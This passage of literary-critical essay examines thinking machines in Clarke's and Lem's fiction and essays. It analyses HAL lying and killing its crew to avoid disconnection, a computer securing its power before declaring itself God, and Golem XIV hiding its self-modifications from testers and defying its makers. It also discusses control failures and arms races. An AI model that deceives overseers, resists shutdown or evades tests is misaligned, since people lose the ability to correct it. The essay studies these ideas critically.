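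Clarke's arithmetic is better than his premise. Most people don't want to know everybody, and a stranger's life has value even if nobody important ever meets them. Clarke notices that the "optimum" might be zero, but an optimum has to be best for someone, and he doesn't say whose interests should count.

He was right that a population can change quickly. From about 3.5 billion people in 1968, a world in which every couple had one child would halve in each generation and reach a million after

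$$\log_2 \frac{3.5 \times 10^9}{10^6} \approx 12$$

generations, or 300 years. Clarke also mentions a faster way. The machines might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hopes "such drastic measures will not be necessary". About one person in 2,300 scores 150 or more, so this would have left 1.5 million people, close to his target.

Clarke was plainly joking, but one reader still remembered the remark some thirty years later. In *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*, the reader admits wondering about making the cut and guesses that it would take a very good day. The joke also depends on the possibility that the machines might decide how many people there should be, which Clarke plays down in the rest of the essay.

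### The Amish

Clarke imagines a peaceful long-term future in which a small, largely nomadic human population wanders a planet that has mostly returned to wilderness, while the machines pursue their own culture in the deep sea and in orbit. He sees no reason why this shouldn't be stable for many centuries. He offers the Amish of Pennsylvania, who reject much of the technology around them and prosper inside a larger society, as "a remote analogy".

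The Amish survive partly because their neighbours need the same things they do. When legislators protect air and water for everybody else, they protect them for the Amish too. Machines don't breathe, and oxygen rusts their parts, so machines that managed the planet for their own convenience would have no such reason to keep it fit for people.

The Amish can also appeal to the people who make the laws. In 1965 Congress exempted many of them from paying into Social Security, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The judges were human and could imagine having a religion and children, and they were applying a constitution that also bound the majority. Clarke describes no court where people could bring a case against the machines.

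Clarke's reason for admiring the Amish also counts against him. He calls them a self-contained agricultural society, but in the same essay he wants to abandon agriculture and let machines do nearly all the work. Unlike the Amish, his people would depend on machines for their food, much as hotel guests depend on the kitchen staff.

The Lenape, who lived in eastern Pennsylvania before Europeans arrived, are a less comforting example. They lost nearly all their land there within a century because they and the settlers had the same needs and wanted the same fields. The best support for Clarke's forecast is therefore his suggestion that machines and people would live in different places. It supports the forecast only while the machines want little from the land, and Clarke admits that their goals will eventually be incomprehensible to us.

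Clarke ends his *Playboy* article with a very short story by Fredric Brown, in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer first makes sure that nobody can cut off its power, and then answers, "Now there is." Clarke suggests that people may be here not to worship God but to create him, after which "it will be time to play." Neither the story nor the suggestion is an argument, but the story does raise a serious point about the power supply, which Clarke doesn't discuss. A machine that has secured its own power no longer has to do what people want.

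### Eighty years apart

*Profiles* ends with a chart of dates up to 2100, which is odd for a book concerned "with what, not with when". Part of the chart, as copied out by tinerj on a pilots' forum, lists artificial intelligence in 2000, machines that exceed human intelligence in 2080 and a "world brain" in 2100. The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere* puts the start of artificial intelligence in the late 1990s and the global library in 2005, while tinerj's copy dates the library to 2010.

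Clarke revised the chart more than once. Author Wars, an online bibliography, lists a second edition of *Chart of the Future* under 1973, a third under 1982 and a "Millennium Edition" under 1999. Neither copy of the dates is labelled with its edition, so the small differences between them may be revisions or different readings of a chart divided into decades.

Clarke gives a very different date in the Caltech talk. He says that nobody knows when ultraintelligent machines will come, then says they will probably come by 2001. The talk dates from about 1970, since he mentions that the satellite Early Bird, launched in 1965, is now five years old. In a later chronology, given in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100*, artificial intelligence reaches the human level in 2020. In the same list, the world abolishes its currencies in 2016 and Clarke celebrates his hundredth birthday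 in an orbiting hotel, so he can't have meant every entry as a forecast.

| Where | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| BBC broadcast, 1964 | Computers that start to think | Within a generation, so about 1990 |
| Caltech talk, about 1970 | Ultraintelligent machines | Probably by 2001 |
| Chart in *Profiles* (tinerj) | Artificial intelligence | 2000 |
| Chart in *Profiles* (tinerj) | Machines more intelligent than people | 2080 |
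| *July 20, 2019*, 1986 | The beginnings of human-level ability | 2019 |
| Later chronology (Flashbak) | Human-level artificial intelligence | 2020 |

The talk and the chart give dates 79 years apart for machines surpassing people. On the chart, artificial intelligence also takes eighty years to surpass human intelligence, while in the essay it takes a few computer generations of a few months each. These two intervals are compatible only if Clarke used "artificial intelligence" on the chart to mean something very modest.

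At Caltech he offered one piece of support. The pace of technology doubles every ten years, he said, so 2001 was really as far off as the 1890s. His rule doesn't give that result. If the last decade brought one unit of change, the one before it brought a half, the one before that a quarter, and all the past together comes to two units. The next three decades would bring

$$2 + 4 + 8 = 14$$

units, seven times as much as the whole of history. On Clarke's rule, people would have matched all the change since the 1890s by about 1980. And even a correct sum would say nothing about how much change a thinking machine requires.

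Clarke's confidence came partly from his experience of predicting spaceflight. In *Prelude to Space*, a novel he wrote in 1947, he predicted the first impact on the Moon for 1959, manned satellites for 1970 and a Moon landing for 1978. The first date was exactly right, and the other two events happened nine years earlier than he predicted, so he concluded that he was too conservative by nature. But rocket engineers knew how much energy they needed and which fuels contained it, whereas nobody in 1970 had a similar figure for intelligence.

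People who score old forecasts disagree about how well writers like Clarke did. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, relied on Arb's scores for Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Dan Luu also reviewed futurists' predictions and judged the record quite bad overall, according to *Dan Luu: futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Scoring is difficult partly because the scorer often has to supply the date. *Profiles* says that surgeons will certainly operate on patients a world away, but it doesn't say when. Arb assumed a date of 1997 and gave the prediction no credit. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, though such operations remain rare.

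The dates of 2019 and 2020 have held up best for machine intelligence. Arb calls the 2019 date "not right but not totally wrong". The chart's date of 2080 now looks much too late for mathematics, where machines have already proved things that specialists could not, but it may still be about right for gardening.

By 1999 Clarke knew that his early dates were wrong. In a postscript to the chapter on machines, he wrote that 1992 had seemed reasonable for a computer like HAL from *2001*, but that building one had proved far harder than any enthusiast imagined. Lip-reading was the only one of HAL's feats he mentions having doubted, and he noted with some amusement that researchers were now working hard on it. In 2016 a neural network from Oxford and Google DeepMind read lips in BBC programmes better than a professional lip-reader.

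## Thinking machines in Clarke's fiction

HAL is the best known of Clarke's thinking machines, but Clarke had written about others before it. In his essays he expects machines to replace people without malice. His fiction is less consistent. One computer serves people faithfully for a billion years, a telephone network wrecks civilisation by accident, and HAL kills four men while following orders.

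### The city that never changes

Diaspar, the city in *The City and the Stars* (1956), has lasted for a billion years. Its Central Computer stores the pattern of every building and citizen, and repairs anything that departs from the stored pattern. Citizens live for about a thousand years, return to storage, and later receive new bodies. Only one in a hundred is alive at any time. If everybody takes equal turns, each citizen lives for 1,000 of every 100,000 years, so each has had about 10,000 lives.

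Diaspar is a homeostat in the strict sense, because the stored patterns set the limits and the computer corrects departures from them. Its founders also saw that a city could be too stable, so they provided a Jester to cause small upsets, and once in a long while the computer creates somebody who has never lived before. The hero, Alvin, is one of these people. Unlike his neighbours, he isn't afraid to leave the city, and the computer helps him do it.

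In his 1962 chapter, Clarke argued that a partnership between people and machines must end because the living part is slow and fragile. In *The City and the Stars*, the Central Computer is faster and tougher than anyone in Diaspar, but it still works for them. The novel is closer to his December 1968 essay for *Playboy*, in which he expects "no areas of conflict" between human and machine societies. It also shows a possible drawback of such stability, since the people of Diaspar are comfortable but have given up exploring and can hardly bear to think about the world outside.

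Alvin also meets a robot whose long-dead master, a prophet, ordered it to keep silent until the Great Ones of his religion arrived. The Central Computer shows the robot an illusion of their arrival, and the robot talks. Nobody gets hurt, partly because the order has a set end condition. That condition also makes the robot's secret less secure, since anyone who can fake the arrival can learn it.

### A telephone network wakes up

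In "Dial F for Frankenstein" (*Playboy*, January 1965), satellites have just linked the world's telephone exchanges into one network, and every telephone rings at once. Engineers discussing this over lunch conclude that the network now has enough switches to work like a brain, and that the ringing was its first cry. Machines connected to the network start to go wrong, as if a baby were playing with them, and by the time people think of switching off the satellites, it is too late.

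In 1962 Clarke had described the brain as ten billion switches wired together. In the story, a network becomes a mind once it has enough switches. But a telephone exchange makes the connections its callers dial, and nothing in the story trains the network or rewards it for useful behaviour, so it has no obvious way to learn.

The network would also think slowly. A signal to a geostationary satellite and back travels at least 72,000 kilometres, which takes about 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. A nerve cell can fire dozens of times in that time. Much of the power of the machine in the essay comes from being a million times faster than a brain, and a mind that depended on satellite links would lose that advantage.

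The story works better as a warning. Its network does enormous damage without hating anybody. Clarke's 1962 chapter concentrated on dismissing the idea of hostile machines and hardly considered machines that do harm through clumsiness.

### What HAL does in the film

Clarke and the director Stanley Kubrick wanted the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to be realistic. As Simson Garfinkel wrote in *Wired* in 1997, they made it as advanced as they thought a computer could be by that year. I. J. Good was one of Kubrick's advisers.

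HAL runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are hibernating. HAL asks Bowman whether he has noticed anything odd about the mission. Moments later it reports that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the antenna pointed at Earth, will soon fail. The astronauts bring the unit inside and find nothing wrong with it. HAL blames human error and suggests putting the unit back to see whether it fails.

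Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them. They agree to try the test, and to disconnect HAL if the unit keeps working. HAL reads their lips. When Poole goes outside to put the unit back, HAL kills him, then turns off the life support of the three sleepers. Bowman, who has gone out to recover Poole's body, has to force his way back in through an emergency airlock. As he finishes disconnecting HAL, a recorded briefing starts to play. He learns that the mission's real purpose concerns a radio signal sent to Jupiter by an alien object on the Moon, and that only HAL had known this on board.

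Nobody in the film connects the secret with the murders. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* quotes Kubrick's 1969 explanation that HAL had an emotional crisis because he "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". This explanation fits Poole's death, which prevents a test that would have proved HAL wrong, but it doesn't account for the first false report, because until then HAL had no mistake to hide.

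HAL's first mistake may need no special explanation. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), calls HAL's supposed infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL uses heuristics, which save time by ignoring possibilities that look unpromising, so it must sometimes ignore the right one. Dennett quotes Turing's remark from the 1940s that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent. If so, HAL's makers were wrong to teach it that it could not make mistakes, because a machine that expected to be wrong occasionally could have accepted the test.

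### The secret in the two novels

In his novel *2001*, published in July 1968, a few months after the film, Clarke blames HAL's breakdown on the secret it has to keep. HAL's makers built it to be truthful, and hiding the purpose of the mission gives it what Clarke says people would call guilt (quoted in LitCharts' *2001*). It starts to make mistakes without realising it. LitCharts notes that HAL might still have coped, but then it faces disconnection, which it takes to be death. It decides to kill the crew and finish the mission alone.

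HAL had reason to know that disconnection need not be permanent, because Mission Control had spoken of disconnecting it temporarily. Dennett suggests that its trainers may not have explained properly that it could wake up again. Disconnection wouldn't have ended the mission either, since Mission Control knew the mission's secret purpose and had two computers of the same type that could run the ship by radio. However, signals took more than 50 minutes to reach Earth, and the controllers promised only that remote control would work at that stage of the voyage.

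In *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Clarke gives a fuller explanation in a secret report by Heywood Floyd, the official who had been in charge of the mission. The President had restricted knowledge of the alien object to people who needed it. Bowman and Poole only had to fly the ship, so nobody told them. HAL had to know because it would continue the mission alone if the crew died. But its designers had built it to process information "without distortion or concealment", and now it had to conceal the object's existence from the two men it worked with.

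According to the report, HAL became paranoid about the people monitoring it from Earth and tried to break the radio link by inventing a fault in the antenna. This direct lie made the conflict worse and also brought HAL into a dispute with the crew. Floyd admits he can only guess at the last step, in which HAL decides that killing the crew is the only way out.

HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, calls the trouble a "Hofstadter-Moebius loop". Clarke doesn't say what repeats in the loop, so the name doesn't help explain the trouble. The earlier novel also gives some evidence that HAL could hide things perfectly well. It could have beaten the astronauts at every game they played, but its programmers made it lose half of them to protect morale. The men knew this and pretended not to. HAL had therefore been concealing its ability for months with no sign of guilt, though Clarke could reply that the men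 weren't deceived.

### Why killing the crew might seem to help

Suppose HAL has orders to give the crew accurate information, to hide the purpose of the mission from them, and to complete the mission with or without them. If an astronaut asks about the purpose, its choices look like this:

| HAL's choice | Accurate? | Secret safe? | Mission continues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
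| Invent an answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Say that it may not answer | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Kill the crew | Yes, since nobody is left to ask | Yes | Yes |

Killing the crew is the only way for HAL to resolve the conflict between its orders and obey them all completely, provided that none of them protects the crew's lives. A dead crew can't ask questions, and if there are no questions, HAL obeys the order to answer them all truthfully, just as a person without a car obeys every speed limit.

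HAL has to lie to get there, however, and each lie breaks the first order. A machine that added up its lies might accept a few now to avoid many later. If it expected 1,000 awkward questions during the rest of the voyage, and the murders required ten lies, killing the crew would save 990. To prevent this by giving each of the five lives a fixed value, the designers would have to make it worth more than

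$$\frac{990}{5} = 198$$

lies. They would do better to forbid killing outright, because a longer voyage would bring more questions and raise the number.

The designers could also have allowed the third choice in the table. Bowman and Poole would then have known there was a secret, but many people work on projects whose full purpose they don't know. If that was too much to reveal, somebody had to tell HAL whether secrecy or accuracy took priority.

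HAL turns off life support for the three hibernating astronauts in its care, though nobody orders it to. Clarke had already given HAL's forerunner a safeguard against this. In an early version of *2001*, part of which he prints in *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, the forerunner is a walking robot called Socrates that looks after two hibernating astronauts. To reassure some visiting congressmen, its designer orders it to switch off all the oxygen. Socrates hesitates and then refuses, because the order violates the first of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being.

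The mission in that version isn't secret either. Clarke says he very much doubts that a government could have hidden it for as long as the film requires. So as he and Kubrick developed the machine, they dropped the law that protected the crew and made the mission secret, which put the crew in danger. The law was not a perfect safeguard, though. The designer is relieved when Socrates refuses, because he knows its circuits might have failed.

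### Human orders or a dangerous machine

In 1962 Clarke wrote that if men and machines ever went to war, men would start it. He could cite HAL as an example, since officials created the conflict. Chandra takes this view in the 1984 film of *2010*, saying HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie". *2001: A Space Odyssey (1968)*, an online entry on computers in film, quotes this line but interprets scenes from the first film as a critique of computers that become more dangerous as they become more sophisticated.

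The second film offers some support for Chandra. The crew have to leave Jupiter in a hurry, and their plan will probably destroy HAL. Mind Matters' *2010* (2026) recounts that they decide to keep the details from it. When HAL begins to question the plan, Chandra tells it the truth, and it thanks him and carries on. If fear of death had been enough to make HAL kill, it should have rebelled here, where it faces destruction and not just disconnection. But the scene is limited evidence, because HAL cooperates only because the scriptwriter decided that it would.

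In the novel, Floyd promises his colleagues that the circumstances behind the murders can never arise again. As he speaks, he is carrying a hidden switch that can disable HAL within a second, and he hasn't told Chandra about it. But he realises that a second is a very long time for a computer. The scene illustrates Clarke's 1962 argument that a machine might escape control through speed alone.

Clarke's drafts provide some evidence for the other reading. Clarke writes that HAL lost mobility but "gained enormously in intelligence" as the story developed, and the earlier, less intelligent Socrates was the one that protected its astronauts. This is the reverse of his claim that intelligence brings cooperation. But Socrates also had Asimov's law and no secret to keep, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of intelligence.

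HAL fits what Clarke said about motives, since it has no animal instincts and bears the crew no grudge. Clarke had offered this as a reason not to worry, but a machine without such motives can still kill people when it is given conflicting orders, as HAL does. The people who gave the orders may be to blame, but that doesn't make the machine less dangerous.

### Stories into essays and back

Clarke imagined a society in the care of machines twenty years before he defended the idea in his *Playboy* essay. *The City and the Stars* is a revision of *Against the Fall of Night*, which first appeared in a magazine in November 1948, according to Gary Westfahl's bibliography of Clarke.

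Other ideas went from the essays into the fiction. In Clarke's 1961 article, which became the 1962 chapter, people temporarily turn into spaceships. In the novel of *2001*, the aliens who visited Earth also turn into spaceships, but they give up flesh and blood for good. Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke’s Prediction* quotes the passage in which they move first their brains and then their thoughts into machines. Later they leave the machines behind too and live as radiation, free of matter, whereas in the essay the machine outlasts its living partner. The novel's next stage of evolution on Earth also comes from a person, Bowman, who becomes a new kind of being while HAL stays behind, disconnected.

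Clarke's ideas are hard to separate from Kubrick's because the two worked on the novel and the film together. Clarke describes revising his manuscript after seeing scenes shot from an earlier version. Olivares points out that this reversed the usual order, in which the film follows the book.

In the 1968 essay, Clarke also discusses other writers' fiction. He calls Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" perhaps the finest story of its kind and quotes the opening, in which a character asks whether a machine can think. He doesn't mention that the machine later loses a game of chess and kills its inventor.

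Clarke uses Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954) to show what might follow the end of work. In the story, automatic factories make so much that people get into trouble unless they use up their quota of goods. Pohl works out the consequences in more detail than Clarke does. The poor have to consume the most, and the hero escapes by setting robots to wear out his goods for him. Clarke says he doesn't take the picture very seriously, but uses it to argue that words such as "labour" and "capital" may change their meaning completely.

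Clarke ends with Fredric Brown's story of a computer that declares itself God, but he changes the plot. In Brown's story the machine makes its declaration at once, and when a frightened man runs to switch it off, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch. In Clarke's version the machine secures its power supply before declaring itself God. Clarke may have misremembered the story, but his machine behaves more like HAL, which kills Poole before the astronauts can disconnect it.

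In his essays, Clarke mostly writes about "the machine" without saying who built it or what they told it to do. HAL has specific orders and a crew of five men in its care, so a reader can change one order and work out what follows. Without the order to keep a secret, HAL has nothing to conceal. If it must keep the secret but also obey Asimov's first law, it might still lie about the antenna, but it can't kill Poole to protect the lie. An engineer could give a real machine the same orders in a simulated spaceship, remove them one at a time, and count how often the crew survives.

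## Thinking machines in Lem's fiction

Ten years before the *Summa*, Lem wrote about a machine that destroys the people who put it in charge. In the twenty-fourth voyage of *The Star Diaries*, the space traveller Ijon Tichy visits the Phools, who have given a machine complete power to bring harmony to their planet and end mass unemployment. They want perfect order but insist on keeping their freedom. According to Wikiwand's article on *The Star Diaries*, the machine turns them all into shiny discs, which it arranges in pleasant patterns.

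Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* traces the story to a 1954 collection, when Polish officials still condemned cybernetics. The Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski counts it among Lem's political satires (Jarzębski 1977, in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*). Lem's readers therefore encountered the governing machine in satire long before he made a serious argument about it.

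### From the Phools to the Economic Regulator

Lem doesn't explain why a machine whose goal is order should choose discs, but Ashby's law suggests a reason. A regulator can increase order by adding responses or by reducing the number of disturbances it has to counter. Choosing discs reduces the disturbances, because discs stay where the machine puts them, whereas people quarrel, move house and go on strike. A thousand Phools who can each be in any of a hundred places have $100^{1000}$ possible arrangements, while a thousand discs in a fixed pattern have only one, which even a very simple machine can maintain.

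The *Summa* contains a milder version of the same idea in Lem's warning that a regulator might gradually make people less intelligent.

The Phools' only safeguard is their demand for freedom, but they don't define freedom. If it means that nobody forces anyone to do anything, a machine can meet that demand by persuading people to walk into the disc factory. The publisher's description on Bookmate describes the Phools as "docilely cooperating in their own destruction".

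In the *Summa*, Lem describes a harm that is much harder to forbid than turning people into discs, as the machine does in the story. His Economic Regulator only promotes a drug against tooth decay, which is less obviously dangerous, and Lem explains step by step how the harm gets past both published plans and a human board.

But the story also covers a case that he left out of the essay. New machines have taken the Phools' jobs, and the unemployed starve beside full warehouses because they have no wages. Making the owners share would limit their freedom, so the Phools ask a machine to find another solution. In the *Summa*, the steel mill still needs workers, even if it treats them badly. The 1954 story is closer to present-day worries that people will lose their bargaining power when machines do the work.

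### The speech of 1959

Another early passage comes from *The Investigation* (1959), a novel about a British detective who has to explain why corpses are disappearing. The speaker is Dr Sciss, a statistician. In February 2016, avturchin (2016) drew attention to the passage on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post, *AI safety in the age of neural networks and Stanislaw Lem*, presents it as a description of two countries' AI systems competing for power. Crain, in *Bayesian realism*, contrasts Sciss's statistical view of the case with the detective's search for somebody's intentions.

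Sciss argues that an arms race can't stop when both sides have enough bombs and missiles to destroy each other. They will then try to improve their commanders' brains, and since nobody can improve a human brain, they will build strategic computers. A chess machine that sees ten moves ahead always beats one that sees eight or nine, so each side will want a machine with more foresight. Each machine will first demand to be made bigger. It will also need more information about society and more influence over it. For example, it may ask for a loan to produce a certain kind of steel. If parliament stops to debate the loan, the other side gains the lead, so parliament will lose its say in such decisions.

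This is positive feedback, which is how Lem later described the Cold War in the opening chapter of the *Summa*. The novel appeared a year before Wiener's warning in *Science*.

Sciss overstates the chess premise. In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It was better at judging which positions deserved attention. His argument still holds, because two rivals could compete over judgement as fiercely as over search depth.

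As a reading of the speech, the post is about half right. Lem does describe competition that pushes two governments into giving their machines more power. But avturchin adds that such a race is possible only if the machines improve themselves rather slowly and exchange data. Sciss mentions neither condition. The first is a reasonable inference, as a little arithmetic shows. If both machines double their ability every $D$ months and one side is $L$ months ahead, the leader's advantage is

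$$2^{L/D}.$$

A six-month lead makes the leading machine only 19 percent better if the doubling time is two years, but 64 times better if it is one month, in which case the contest is probably over. The second condition is weaker, because two rivals could stay level by spending similar amounts without sharing anything.

The post also raises the concern that competition will corrupt the machines' values, which isn't in the speech either. Sciss's computers keep doing what their owners built them to do. Sciss says he is only drawing conclusions, not making a forecast, but the distinction is thin because he then insists that the process has already begun. Still, it matters that the speaker is an eccentric in a detective novel, because Lem can give him an argument without having to vouch for it.

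### Machines that win without intelligence

Clarke wrote in 1962 that struggle and conflict develop intelligence. In *The Invincible*, published in the same year as the *Summa*, Lem imagines a planet where conflict has eliminated intelligence. Visitors left machines there millions of years ago, and the machines have competed and evolved ever since. The large, clever ones have died out. The main survivors are tiny metal "flies", each almost helpless on its own. When something disturbs them, they gather in a black cloud, and their combined magnetic field wipes the memory of any person or computer inside it.

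Some invented numbers show how a swarm can beat a much better machine. Suppose a large machine destroys 100 flies a second, while a single fly would need 10,000 seconds to disable it. If $n$ flies attack together, the last one dies after $n/100$ seconds, and on average half of them are alive during that time. They win if

$$\frac{n}{2} \times \frac{n}{100} \ge 10{,}000, \quad \text{that is, if } n \ge 1{,}414.$$

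If engineers make the large machine twice as destructive and twice as tough, the swarm needs only twice as many flies. Each fly requires very little material and sunlight, so the swarm can easily keep up.

The crew of the *Invincible* consider ways of taking revenge but, as Jarzębski puts it, they finally recognise the right of the planet's inhabitants to live, and they go home. Revenge would have been pointless anyway, because the cloud has no plan to abandon and can't learn from punishment.

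*The Invincible* and the information farm in the *Summa* both depict selection. Scientists running the farm decide that the most accurate models will survive, so selection there produces knowledge, while nobody sets the rule on the novel's planet and selection produces whatever is hardest to kill. Both books appeared in 1964, so their publication dates don't show which version Lem thought of first.

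### *The Cyberiad*

*The Cyberiad* (1965) is a book of comic fairy tales about two robot engineers, Trurl and Klapaucius, who can build almost anything. In one tale, Trurl builds a Perfect Adviser for King Mandrillion. The king doesn't want to pay, and the Adviser helps him defeat every attempt to make him. Trurl can't outwit his own machine, so he attacks the king's trust in it by sending it harmless letters. The king's agents suspect a code, and their experts find hidden messages. The king becomes so afraid of a plot that he has the Adviser taken apart.

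The Adviser works properly throughout, but it can't prove its loyalty. A loyal machine would deny plotting, and so would a treacherous one. By Bayes' rule, its denial leaves the odds where they were:

$$\text{new odds of treason} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{traitor})}{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{loyal})} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1}{1}.$$

The same applies to the secret messages if the experts are clever enough to find one in any letter. The king mistakenly treats each new message as further evidence.

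In the *Summa*, the people who supervise Lem's Coordinators have a similar difficulty, because they can't judge a machine's advice without consulting another machine. Unlike the king, who destroys a good adviser, they end up obeying too readily. Lem probably wrote at least part of the passage on the Coordinators after 1964, so the fairy tale may well be older than the essay's version of the problem.

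In *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, Trurl's worst failure is, in Lem's words, "the product of a great perfection." Trurl meets an exiled tyrant and consoles him by building a tiny kingdom in a box, with subjects he can oppress. Trurl is pleased with himself until Klapaucius asks whether the subjects suffer. Trurl says they only behave as if they did. Klapaucius replies that a perfect imitation of suffering is suffering, and that Trurl has made the imitation perfect. When the two return, they find that the subjects have escaped the box and overthrown the tyrant.

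A worse engineer would have done less harm, just as a less efficient steel mill would have hurt its competitors less. Klapaucius's argument repeats Lem's rule from the *Summa* that a machine nobody can tell from a person is conscious, and it has the same gap. But the story applies the rule to an engineer's duties, as Lem did again in "Non Serviam".

*Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, a recent essay, connects large language models with another of Trurl's inventions, the Electronic Bard. Before building this poetry machine, Trurl reads thousands of tons of verse. He then realises that a poet's mind is largely the product of the poet's civilisation, which is the product of earlier ones, and so on back to the beginning of the world. He therefore has to simulate the whole of history to program one poet.

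In the comic story, Lem recognises that most of a mind's abilities come from the culture around it, a point missing from the *Summa*'s account of the intelligence amplifier. He overestimated the work needed to give a machine that culture, though, because engineers could use existing writing instead of re-enacting history.

### How the Pentagon built a philosopher

Lem returned to Sciss's strategic computers in *Golem XIV*. He published the first part in 1973 and completed the book in 1981. *Imaginary Magnitude* presents it as a volume from 2047, containing lectures by a machine, a foreword by one of the scientists who work with it, and a hostile introduction by a retired general.

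As Sciss had expected, the nuclear and missile races lead to a third race, for the best strategic mind. Only the United States seems to be competing. Soviet scientists say they aren't building such machines, but the CIA, making the same mistake as King Mandrillion, takes the complete lack of news as a sign that they are building them in great secrecy.

The general's introduction takes up the paradox of the designer from the *Summa*, including the man who lifts himself by his own hair. He answers that the engineers don't have to build a superior mind, only an "embryo" good enough to improve itself. He compares it to a lump of uranium, which must reach a critical mass before its reaction can keep going. Clarke had mentioned no such threshold for his own chain reaction. But the general says he can't go into details about the threshold for minds, "for obvious reasons", so Lem can use military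 secrecy to avoid describing the mechanism that an essay would have to explain.

The programmers build obedience to the President and the national interest into the machines' structure, rather than teaching them ethics as people learn it. These commands work like physical urges, which people can't remove by an act of will. A Professor Patch warns that a sufficiently intelligent computer may cross an "axiological threshold" and question every value it has. He adds that if it can't disobey directly, it will find an indirect way to do so. Officials mock his warning, and their confidence grows when a computer built for moral reliability passes every test.

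The later machines behave differently. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence. Golem XIV says it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or America's position in the world, and doesn't change its mind when officials threaten to dismantle it. Another machine, Honest Annie, stops answering anyone after completing nine months of education. The United States has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", called luminal because they run on light.

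An expert witness explains that the highest intelligence can't be the humblest slave. This is close to Clarke's belief that intelligence improves character, except that Lem expects indifference rather than cooperation. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis raises the same objection to both views. A strategist that judged every proposed change by its present goals would refuse to give up those goals, however intelligent it was.

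The plot is easier to defend if Golem loses its goals by accident. Lem writes that it has rebuilt itself many times. If each rebuilding had a 95 percent chance of leaving the original loyalties intact, the chance that they survived fifty rebuildings would be

$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%.$$

Golem also hid these changes. It later told a congressional committee that it had informed no one, just as Daedalus did not tell King Minos about the properties of feathers and wax. So the tests on earlier machines could not have warned the Pentagon, because they showed how those machines behaved when tested, and Golem became a different machine afterwards.

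Somebody in the Pentagon orders soldiers to dismantle Golem and Annie, but the guards won't let them in. In Lem's story "Limfater's Formula", an inventor destroys a superior mind he has built. Destroying it protects people only if nobody else can build one, and in an arms race somebody will probably try.

### What Golem teaches

In its first lecture, on human beings, Golem says they wrongly think of themselves as the high point of evolution, which does not aim at better organisms. In Golem's account, the genetic code survives by being copied, and a body is only a means of copying it. New species begin as copying errors. A body needs to last just long enough to reproduce, so evolution does not improve it beyond that.

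Golem argues that evolution's products have got worse. Early algae lived directly on sunlight, whereas animals have to eat plants or one another. Golem considers intelligence a makeshift solution to the problems of one such animal, and predicts that people will eventually have to choose between staying as they are and giving up their natural form to become more intelligent.

Golem's facts are sound. As a rough rule, each step in a food chain passes on about a tenth of the energy, so 1,000 units stored in plants support about 100 units in grazing animals and 10 in the animals that hunt them. But whether one organism is "worse" than another depends on the measure. Algae depend less on other organisms than wolves do, but wolves can solve more kinds of problems. Golem judges organisms by their independence and gives no reason why its audience should do the same.

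A later lecture, the forty-third, is about Golem itself and describes intelligence as a series of levels with gaps between them. To cross a gap, a mind has to rebuild itself on a new plan without being able to fully predict what it will become, and it can't communicate with anyone while it does so. Golem ranks above people, and Honest Annie ranks above Golem. In the afterword, Golem too has stopped talking.

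Golem's account is more cautious than Clarke's, in which each machine quickly designs a better one. A machine might stay at one level for a long time because it can't find a way to the next or doesn't want to risk the transition.

Another part of *Imaginary Magnitude*, a prospectus for an encyclopedia of the future, defines the levels precisely. Each level has its own language, which packs long descriptions into short words, as English packs "a business whose customers stay in their cars" into "drive-in". One sentence in the language that Golem mostly uses would take about 135 years to say in ordinary words, or roughly ten billion words at 150 words a minute. People can't shorten the translation, because they would have to understand it first, and nobody lives long enough to hear it.

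Whether they are really stuck depends on repetition. Suppose people build up vocabulary in stages, and define each new word by ten simpler ones. After ten stages, a single word stands for

$$10^{10}$$

ordinary words. If the same parts keep recurring, a student might need only ten definitions. If no part ever recurs, the student needs more than a billion. As with the gnostic machine in the *Summa*, Lem assumes that there is no short version and doesn't show it.

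### Why the lecturer is a machine

According to Jarzębski, Lem's first novel, *The Astronauts* (1951), slows down whenever Lem lectures readers on computers or rockets. *Golem XIV* solves this problem by making the lecturer, a machine, the main character, since readers want to know what such a machine would talk about.

Lem gave a different reason in an interview, *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (Csicsery-Ronay, 1986). Csicsery-Ronay asked whether geniuses such as Golem were attempts at autobiography, and Lem replied that the problem had determined the character. Difficult problems needed the best available minds, he said, just as a patient with bad kidneys needs a urologist and not a cobbler. A nonhuman speaker is an obvious choice for an argument that people overrate themselves.

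The drawback of the device is that Golem can be rude about humanity without answering for it, and seldom faces a good objection. The scientist who writes the foreword explains that most of what Golem says is unsuitable for publication, often because nobody alive could understand it. Readers therefore have to take its superiority largely on trust. The arguments they do see are ones that Lem could think of, as he admitted when he told Csicsery-Ronay that the mental life of such characters was all his own.

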